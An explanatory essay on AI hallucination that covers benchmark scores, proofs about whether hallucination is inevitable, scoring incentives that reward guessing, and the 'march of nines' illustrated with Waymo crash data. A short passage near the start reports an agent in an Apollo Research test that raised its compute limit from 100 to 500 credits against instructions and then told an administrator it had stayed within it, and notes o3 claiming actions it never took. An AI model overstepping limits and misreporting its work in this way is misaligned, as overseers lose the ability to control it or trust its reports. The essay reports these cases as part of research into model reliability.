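These results are poor evidence that training models to reason makes them hallucinate, because o1 is a reasoning model too. A proper test would compare the same model before and after that training. OpenAI said more research was needed to find the cause. The increase from o1 to o3 was also much smaller on SimpleQA than on PersonQA, and it didn't continue into the next generation. On short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini, another reasoning model, gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini.

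Question-and-answer tests also miss false reports about an agent's own work. Transluce, a research group, found that o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. The system card describes a related case from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo gave an agent 100 computing credits for a training job and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo's tests strongly push a model towards a goal, so they show that such false reports can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

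### How AA-Omniscience works

The best continuous record since then comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues used an AI agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative publications. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The agent rewrote or discarded ambiguous questions, and the researchers tested the rest on models from several companies to make sure the questions were hard enough.

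One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong. A second model grades the answers.

The model under test has no web access or documents. It is told that abstaining is better than being wrong and that it should answer only if it is confident. A wrong answer therefore means the model either guessed against instructions or was confident of something false. These two failures might need different remedies, but the test can't distinguish between them.

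The questions are deliberately hard, so the error rates are probably much higher than most users would see. These rates are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a chatbot misleads someone who asks about a well-known film.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the Omniscience Index, or net score (correct answers minus wrong ones). Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were each more accurate, at 39% compared with 36% for Opus, but their conditional hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, compared with 48% for Opus. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest conditional rate in the paper, at 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly, so it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

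A low conditional rate can be almost useless on its own. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on the benchmark's results page that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that size can't know much about the 42 professional subjects tested, so it presumably got this rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

### The scores from November 2025 to October 2026

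The table shows results for the three largest American developers on the original 6,000 questions. Where Artificial Analysis or the press reported only two of the four measures, the other two are calculated from those and may be off by about a point.

| Developer | Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Conditional rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
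| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 19% | 51% | 44 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 40% | 88% | 13 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 51% | 7% | 15% | 44 |

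Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in the month the benchmark launched. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it led mainly because of its accuracy, which was 14 percentage points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous best. But when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a false one nearly nine times out of ten instead of declining to answer.

Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a conditional rate 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Accuracy hardly changed: Artificial Analysis by then listed 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer one. If Google had only made the model decline to answer more often, it would have lost many correct answers along with the wrong ones. Either Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones,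 or it had learned enough new facts to make up for the lucky guesses it no longer made.

By contrast, the conditional rate for OpenAI's models rose slightly before it fell. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis, but its net score of 20 implies a conditional rate of about 86%, slightly worse than GPT-5's. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, a later model, was about 51%.

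Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of the models in the table. When it lacks the right answer, it gives a false one about 73% of the time, compared with about 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. But it lacks the right answer on only a third of the questions, compared with nearly two thirds for the older model, so it gives false answers to 24% of all questions and the older model to 31%. The models therefore rank in opposite orders on the two hallucination rates, as in the invented case of 100 questions.

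The conditional rate covers a different set of questions for each model, so Fable's higher rate doesn't necessarily mean it is more prone to guess when it doesn't know the answer. The questions a strong model still gets wrong may be the ones with a tempting false answer. Some may also have had wrong answer keys, which would make a correct answer count as a hallucination. Artificial Analysis later corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. As models improve, flawed questions make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes.

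### Argon and Astra

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026, and the press soon compared it with GPT-6 Astra. Tom's Hardware, in its French edition, gave Argon 51% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 15%, and Astra 63% and 51%. Someone reading those figures quickly might think that Astra states a falsehood in half of its answers. But both rates are conditional, and the wrong-answer shares are much lower:

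Argon: 0.15 × (100% − 51%) = 7% of all questions

Astra: 0.51 × (100% − 63%) = 19% of all questions

Argon therefore gives 51 correct answers and 7 wrong ones per 100 questions, while Astra gives 63 correct and 19 wrong. Both have a net score of 44.

Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives Astra a rate of 54% instead of 51%. The two outlets may have used figures from different effort settings. The September results page from Artificial Analysis lists Astra's net score as 44 at the "high" setting and 43 at "xhigh", which lets the model reason for longer. With 63% accuracy, a rate of 51% gives a net score of 44 and a rate of 54% gives 43. Engadget also gives 54% for another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so it may instead have repeated that figure by mistake. Astra is wrong on 19% of all questions if the rate is 51%, and on 20% if it is 54%.

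The two models tie only because the net score gives false and correct answers equal weight. If a false answer does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, which could easily be true in a legal filing, Argon scores 14 and Astra scores −31. If the harm is only a fifth of the good, perhaps because the user will check every answer anyway, Astra leads 59 to 50.

Argon is wrong in about one in eight of the answers it gives, and Astra in nearly one in four.

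Argon's lower rate of false answers may be due more to caution than to better judgement of what it knows. If Astra withheld 23 or 24 of its answers per 100 questions, and half of those were wrong, its results would almost exactly match Argon's. Nearly a quarter of Astra's answers are wrong, so the withheld ones would only need to be wrong about twice as often as its answers overall. A model could achieve that if its confidence were even a moderately good guide to whether its answers were right.

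### Why Argon scored 4% on the new version

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, and Argon's conditional rate is now 4%, down from 15%, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so the fall isn't evidence that Google improved the model. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to the methodology, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected faulty ones.

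The corrections may explain part of Argon's fall. Argon was marked wrong on only 7% of the old questions, so if two or three in every 100 had a wrong answer key, those could account for a large part of its errors. They would make up a much smaller share of the errors for a model marked wrong on 19% or 24%. Artificial Analysis doesn't give separate results for the corrected questions, so this is only a guess.

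A rate of 4% also doesn't measure how much Argon gets right. Its net score isn't among the top three on the new version, the lowest of which is 46. Since it gave so few wrong answers, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released about two weeks after Argon, now leads with a net score of 54. Together with its conditional rate of 11%, this implies that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on this version too, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% of all questions wrongly, for a conditional rate of about 69%. Carbon is nine points less accurate than Fable but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers.

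Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) says in its headline that Carbon is the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has the best net score, but Argon has a lower conditional rate and almost certainly a lower share of wrong answers. Google says Carbon makes fewer unsupported claims than Argon, which could be true of longer responses even though Carbon guesses more often on this test.

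Developers could have trained their models on the published questions. Across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 are almost identical. This suggests the two sets are similarly difficult, but the company made the comparison at launch, before developers had much chance to train on the new public set.

### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI reported a much lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra than Artificial Analysis did, and then changed its figure twice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked the changes through archived copies of the announcement page. The page listed rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the afternoon of 3 September, 2% and 9.4% a few hours later, and 4.2% and 12.2% again by the next evening.

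OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version and how it is run. Noise of that size is as large as the result when the reported figure is 4%, though it is acceptable on a coding test where a model scores 58%.

Astra's rate was seven or eight points lower than its predecessor's in every version of the page, so the changes did not affect which model did better. The relative size of the improvement is less certain, because Astra makes about a third as many errors as its predecessor on one pair of figures and about a fifth as many on the other.

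Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about this evaluation and leaves out even the number of test items. Without that number, the questions or the instructions, outsiders can't tell why OpenAI's rate is 4.2% when Astra gets 19% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong, though easier questions could account for all of the difference.

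Google published far more about Argon, in a 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the report that hallucinations were down, but complained that he often couldn't tell what the scores meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. According to Tom's Hardware, two sources told Bloomberg that Argon might suffer from "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model for test scores at the expense of the product. That is a reason to put more weight on outside tests, though a developer can tune a model for those as well.

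### When the model can look things up

Tests of a model's memory may exaggerate the problem, because most people who need a fact from a chatbot now use one that can search the web. Search helps a great deal, but it can still leave a high error rate on hard questions. On HalluHard, a benchmark that starts conversations with 950 opening questions and continues each for three turns, Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the best models of its time, was wrong in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Several newer Claude models have come out since, so these figures are probably out of date.

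Search also introduces a new kind of error, because the model can misreport what it finds. Tests for this error check whether a source document supports each statement, whereas AA-Omniscience checks whether the statement is true. The start-up Oumi checked for both support and truth in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes the work, which Oumi did for the New York Times using 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA. Oumi ran the first round in October, when Gemini 2 wrote the summaries, and the second in February, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

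Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, which cut errors by 40%. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, so the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 54% to 40%. The newer model was better for readers who trusted the summaries but worse for those who clicked through to check them, because the linked pages less often showed whether an answer was correct.

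In some of the errors, the system found the right page but misread it. Asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found a suitable tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. In another case, it found the page that lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame but said there was no record of his induction.

The percentages are uncertain, partly because Oumi checked the answers with its own AI model, which also makes mistakes. Google called the study flawed, arguing that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't resemble what people search for. SimpleQA is also harder than ordinary searches, because OpenAI built it from questions that at least one model had failed. These problems don't obviously explain why support from the linked pages got so much worse between the two rounds, unless the checking model was stricter with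 the newer summaries.

Professional work with documents needs a stricter standard than an average error rate, because one invented clause can ruin a contract. Artificial Analysis applies such a standard in its version of a legal benchmark made by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. The benchmark has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. A panel of three AI judges checks each document against the sources, and a document with one material hallucination scores zero even if it meets every other requirement. Under a rule like this, a model that makes one false statement in every 100 would fail on most documents with a few hundred statements.

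### Slow, uneven or sudden

A developer can lower the share of wrong answers by teaching the model more facts or by getting it to abstain more often. The three companies have combined these methods in very different proportions.

Google cut its share of wrong answers from 40% to 7% between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon. The whole improvement came from abstaining more, since Argon gives slightly fewer correct answers than the older model. Anthropic's share fell only from 31% to 24% between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, and all of that drop came from greater knowledge, since the newer model abstains less readily. OpenAI's share fell from 49% to 19% between GPT-5 and Astra, with greater knowledge and more abstention contributing about equally.

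Progress was uneven across companies. It was sudden at Google and could be called slow only at Anthropic, where accuracy still nearly doubled. Google's results on this measure count against the sceptics' claim that reliability improves more slowly than capability, because its models' false answers fell more than fivefold in under a year while their factual recall stayed the same. Anthropic's results fit the claim better. OpenAI's conditional rate got worse from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and then fell by 35 points, so a few releases are a poor basis for extrapolating in either direction.

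The size of the jumps suggests that a model's willingness to abstain depends a lot on what its developer trains for. The remaining errors may not disappear as quickly. Some are guesses that a more cautious model would withhold, but others are falsehoods that the model states with high confidence, and more caution won't remove those.

The remaining errors are also far too common for unsupervised work that depends on recall. About one in 14 of the answers Carbon gives on version 1.1 is wrong, which is only slightly better than one nine (90%) of reliability. It gives no full answer to more than a third of the questions, so a person or a search tool has to supply the missing fact. A missing fact is much easier to manage than a false one, because the user can see that something is missing, but an agent that has to ask for help on every third hard question hasn't automated the job.

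## Whether hallucination is inevitable or a product of training incentives

Several research groups have published proofs that language models must hallucinate. The proofs cover either models that have to answer every question or models that have been through only the first stage of training, so they don't apply to a finished product that is allowed to reply "I don't know." Adam Kalai of OpenAI and his co-authors, who proved two of these results, say that hallucination is not inevitable. They think it persists largely because developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing.

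### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computer program that takes in text and always returns text. They assume that every prompt has exactly one correct reply, given by a "ground truth function". By their definition, a model hallucinates if it gives a different reply to even one prompt.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. It starts with any set of models that a program could list one after another, such as all models that work within the kind of time limit that every current model obeys. It numbers the models from 0 upwards and numbers all possible prompts in the same way. It then defines a truth function, which sets the correct reply to each prompt, so that the correct reply to prompt 0 differs from model 0's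 reply, the correct reply to prompt 1 differs from model 1's reply, and so on, which makes every model in the list wrong at least once.

A small change to the argument makes every model wrong on infinitely many prompts. If the correct reply to prompt k is defined to differ from the replies of models 0 through k, then model 5 is wrong on prompt 5 and every later prompt. Having models check one another does not prevent this, because a group of models working together is itself a larger model.

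The proof assumes almost nothing about the models, so it holds for any design and any amount of training data. But Xu and colleagues define the correct answers specifically to contradict the models, and nobody has shown that the facts of history or contract law behave like this. Their definition of hallucination also includes "I don't know" unless that is the correct answer.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. They also say their theorem covering all models doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the truth from an outside source, such as a search engine or a calculator. They add that their work doesn't explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computing abilities, which must include nearly all the factual questions in tests such as AA-Omniscience.

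Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, defend inevitability with a less artificial example, the halting problem. The problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and they point out that programmers really do ask whether a loop will end. Suppose a model answered yes or no for every program and was wrong about only finitely many. Adding a table of corrections for those would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

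However, the model could reply that it can't tell. Mohsin and colleagues count that as a failure too, because it leaves the question unanswered, but a programmer would much rather have no answer than a false one. Their paper also repeats the diagonal argument, but its proof that every model fails infinitely often contains an error. At prompt k they contradict model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so they contradict each model only once. The proof by Xu and colleagues doesn't have this error. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that sample their replies, using a truth function that makes each model's most probable reply wrong on some prompt.

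### How often the unavoidable errors happen

A model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still almost never be wrong in use. Suppose half of all users send prompt 0, a quarter send prompt 1, an eighth send prompt 2, and so on. A model that is right on prompts 0 through 29 and wrong on all later ones will give a false reply to about one in a billion prompts.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) build their objection on this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the negative result by showing that a single truth function can make every possible model fail infinitely often. They then prove that developers can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as they like with a suitable training method and enough good data, provided they know roughly how long prompts tend to be. Both theorems hold. Suzuki and colleagues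 conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, it comes from the data or the training method, not the limits of computation.

Their positive theorem isn't much of a guide to practice either. It assumes nothing about the structure of language, so it can't rely on a model learning from one question how to answer a similar one, and it may require far more data than anyone could collect. Neither theorem predicts how often a real model will be wrong.

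### Facts that appear once in the training data

The theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* predicts a hallucination rate, but only for base models. A base model is the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then turns the base model into an assistant.

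The theorem assumes that the base model is calibrated, which here describes what the model writes, not the confidence it states. Claims that a calibrated model makes about once in a million documents also appear, on average, about once in a million real documents. The theorem applies only to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from other facts.

Suppose a fifth of the birthdays mentioned in the training data appear there only once. If someone removed one mention at random, there would be a one in five chance that the data no longer contained that birthday. The next birthday somebody writes about is in much the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of birthdays in new text will be missing from the training data. Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed.

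A calibrated model has to match the pattern of real text, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes will be ones it has never seen. It can only guess these dates and will get about one in 365 right, so almost 20% of its statements about birthdays will be hallucinations. It could avoid this by writing about obscure people less often than real documents do, but then it would predict text less accurately. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) studies this trade-off using statements about films and describes it as a tension between calibration and the truth about rare facts.

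Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Post-training can reduce it, though it makes the model somewhat less calibrated. There is no statistical reason for even a base model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent books and articles, because arithmetic follows rules and most publications appear in the training data many times. The invented court cases that got lawyers fined were probably avoidable for the same reason, since courts and lawyers cite real cases repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references for other reasons, such as limited capacity to store their training data.

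Their original bound is actually useless for birthdays. It subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, and with one true date for every 364 false ones that comes to 82 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues repaired this in 2025 and also allowed for prompts and for replies of "I don't know". Let s be the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers, N the number of examples, w the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ a measure of miscalibration. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

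error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s = 20%, w = 364, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. This bound can't be raised much. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every date it has seen and guesses the others at random, and its error rate in this example would be at most about 20.1%.

### From judging statements to generating them

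The 2025 result follows from a more general one that links writing true statements to recognising them. Let V be the number of plausible statements that are valid and E the number that are false, and assume the training text contains only valid ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half are false statements picked at random.

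A base model can take this test even though nobody trained it to. Label a statement valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/E, and false otherwise. If this procedure mislabels a share m of the test items, then the probability that the model generates a false statement satisfies

error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model and real text produce statements above the threshold. The proof has five steps:

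1. Consider the false statements that the procedure wrongly labels valid. Each makes up 1/(2E) of the test. But the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as they add to m.
2. Now consider the valid statements that the procedure wrongly labels false. They are half as common in the test as in real text. Twice their contribution to m is therefore equal to the share of real text that lies below the threshold. Call this share R.
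3. By the definition of δ, at least R − δ of what the model generates also lies below the threshold.
4. At most V/E of what it generates can be both valid and below the threshold, because there are only V valid statements and each of these has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest, which is at least R − δ − V/E, is false.
5. Adding the false statements above the threshold to those below it gives the bound.

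For a birthday missing from the training data, the model can do no better on the test than a coin toss. Suppose the procedure accepts a share q of all possible dates. It rejects the true date with probability 1 − q and accepts a randomly chosen false date with probability q. Each kind of item makes up half of the test, so on average the procedure mislabels half of the items for any q. If 20% of birthdays are missing, the mislabeled share m is at least about 10% and the error rate is at least about 20%, minus the small corrections.

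The bound limits a model's error rate only when δ is small. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model that produced statements above the threshold too often could improve its predictions by making them all slightly less likely. Post-training doesn't, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and it satisfies the bound because its δ is large. This kind of calibration matters little in an assistant, since users don't need the assistant to reproduce the statistics of the internet.

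The general result also covers errors that better models can avoid. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscounting to a poor model, not to missing information. Reasoning can fix that kind of error, but it can't recover a fact that nobody recorded, such as a person's birthday.

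### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after it because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess then always has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even if its chance of being right is one in 365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and which version of a model to release, so they can unintentionally select for guessing.

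Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and to state this in the question. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs three points. (The 2025 paper prints two, but its own formula gives three.)

OpenAI's comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA shows how much the scoring matters. Per 100 questions, the older o4-mini gave 24 right answers and 75 wrong ones, and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22 and 26. Their totals under different penalties would be:

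| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

Under ordinary marking, which does not penalize false answers, the older model scores higher than the newer one, although it gives nearly three times as many false answers. It scores lower once the penalty for a false answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a correct one. With a penalty of one point or more, both models score lower than a model that never answers. But neither model was told about a penalty, and they might have abstained more often if they had been.

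In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple technique for reducing hallucination. With the technique, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

The technique lowered every model's ordinary accuracy score, because it removed some correct answers along with the false ones. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the technique improved every model's score at every penalty, including a penalty of zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. A developer would therefore have rejected the technique if it went by accuracy, but adopted it if it used the new scores.

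This is good evidence about which techniques the new scores favour, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models on them. Their results also suggest that telling a model the scoring rules isn't enough. The models abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, yet without the technique all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine. At a penalty of three, that means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. The models were too confident, and the new scores help with that only if developers use them to train better judgement.

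Better scoring may not be enough for other reasons too. Mohsin and colleagues agree that tests reward confident invention, but they also attribute hallucination to the theoretical limits, gaps and errors in training data, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. New leaderboards also wouldn't change what customers want, so a company whose users prefer a doubtful answer to no answer would still have a reason to sell a model that guesses.

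### What reinforcement learning does to refusals

A training experiment gives more direct support to the incentive account. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) wrote math problems that were unsolvable because they lacked necessary information or were ambiguous. For example, a question about how much someone spent on apples might give the price but not the number of apples. The right response is to point out what is missing.

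The standard reinforcement learning that developers use to improve reasoning could cut models' refusal rate on unanswerable problems by more than 80%. A model that had refused 50 out of 100 such problems would then refuse fewer than 10 and invent answers to the rest. This is to be expected if training rewards only correct final answers, since a refusal never earns a reward. When Shi and colleagues made unanswerable problems 10% of the training material, they restored much of the models' tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

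The fix took little effort, which suggests that this kind of hallucination was a side effect of how developers had set up the training. It may not work as well for factual questions. A model can detect an incomplete mathematics problem by reading it carefully, but it can't tell from the wording of a question about somebody's birthday whether it has seen the date, so it has to judge its own memory.

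### What abstention costs

Kalai and colleagues offer a simple counterexample to the claim that every language model must hallucinate. A system could answer questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It could name the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it would never state a falsehood. Xu and colleagues would still say that it hallucinates, because they define hallucination as failing to give the correct reply, which the system does for most prompts. On the more usual definition, a plausible falsehood, the counterexample succeeds, but the system would answer so few questions that hardly anyone would buy it.

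The number of questions a model must leave unanswered to be more useful depends on its discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model would get 60 out of 100 questions right and 40 wrong if it answered them all. With perfect discrimination, it could withhold the 40 wrong answers and keep all 60 right ones. If its confidence gave no indication of which answers were right, cutting the wrong answers from 40 to four would also cut the right ones from 60 to six.

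Greater knowledge doesn't always make a model better at judging whether it can answer a question. OpenAI's summary of the research, also by Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can respond that it doesn't know the language, whereas a model with some knowledge has to work out whether that is enough to answer.

Other theorists have found a similar trade-off without assuming calibration. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and others that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A developer can choose which failure to accept.

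The low conditional rates of late 2026, such as Gemini 4 Argon's 15% and 4% on the two versions of AA-Omniscience, are consistent with the incentive account but don't confirm it, because the scores don't show what Google changed in training. Developers can remove most false answers to short factual questions, and none of the theorems sets a floor near the rates above 80% that several leading models had in 2025. But Argon got only about half of the original version's questions right, so its low rate came with many unanswered questions.

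### Long reports

Success on short questions doesn't show that developers can remove hallucinations from long documents. A report may make hundreds of claims, and under Kalai and colleagues' framework, the whole report is an error if any one of them is false. Suppose each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, independently of the others. A report with 200 claims then has an 18% chance of containing at least one falsehood. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one false claim in 20,000.

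Abstaining is also harder in a report, because the model can't just decline the task. It has to decide claim by claim what to include, leave out or mark as uncertain. Right-or-wrong marking gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail. Readers can easily see when a model has declined to answer a question, but they may not notice when it has left an important but uncertain fact out of a report. A conditional rate of 4% on one-line answers is very weak evidence of how well a model makes these choices.

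There is more theoretical reason for optimism when a model works from documents. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must misreport a text it has been given, because a checker could compare each claim with the source and remove those that don't match. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-4 reduced such errors more than it reduced errors about the world at large. The same reasoning should apply to an agent that falsely reports that its tests passed, since the test record is available. These are some of the most harmful errors an unsupervised agent can make, and the arguments about rare facts don't show that they are unavoidable. But removing them requires a checker that catches nearly every mismatch, and the theorems don't show how to build one or what it would cost to run.

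## What each further step towards near-perfect reliability costs

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at the car maker Tesla from 2017 to 2022, calls the route from a good demonstration to a dependable product a "march of nines". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work". By his rule, going from 90% to 99% reliability takes as much work as reaching 90% did, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%.

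The time it takes to reach high reliability depends heavily on whether each extra nine takes the same amount of work as the last or more. Suppose the first nine, 90% reliability, takes a year. If every later nine also takes a year, the system reaches 99.999% after five years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, it gets there after 31 years.

Progress can look like it is slowing even if each extra nine of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9%) takes the same amount of work, because each nine prevents only a tenth as many failures as the one before. For a system that handles 1,000 requests a day, the first nine prevents 900 failures a day, the second prevents 90 and the third prevents 9.

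Karpathy guessed that his team gained two or three nines of reliability in about five years, or 20 to 30 months per nine. He was speaking loosely and gave no figures for the work involved, so this is an experienced engineer's impression.

Whether each nine takes the same amount of work depends on how common the different causes of failure are. Suppose engineers always fix the most common cause first. If each cause produces half as many failures as the one before it, every three or four fixes cut the failure rate tenfold, as Karpathy's rule requires. But rare causes may form a long tail, with the tenth most common cause producing a hundredth as many failures as the first, and the hundredth a ten-thousandth as many. Each nine would then take about ten times as many fixes as the last.

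### The self-driving record

Karpathy dates the first demonstrations of self-driving to the 1980s, when a truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads. In about 2014, a friend gave him a ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car. It drove perfectly, and he thought a product was close. Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. That was about six years after that ride and 34 years after the truck.

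Waymo's service then took several more years to grow. Weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Both complete more than 99.999% of miles (five nines) without an injury crash. Waymo's rate is 82% lower, an improvement of about three quarters of a nine. Its rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries is 95% lower, an improvement of 1.3 nines.

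Those figures are Waymo's own, but independent researchers found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body for American car insurers, counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but that Waymo did slightly worse than people in Austin, where the sample was small.

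The number of nines also depends on what counts as a failure. Federal rules require Waymo to report any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property, and its cars had 797 such crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). At about 50 million miles a quarter, that is roughly eight per million miles, one nine worse than the rate of injury crashes. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, complains that overall safety figures give too little weight to rare cases and embarrassing traffic jams. Injury rates also make the cars look slightly safer than they are, because empty cars have no passengers to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger.

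Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has barely changed since it started publishing comparisons. In December 2023, after seven million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The figure is now 82% after 271 million miles. One could read this as evidence that the next nine of reliability is very hard to reach.

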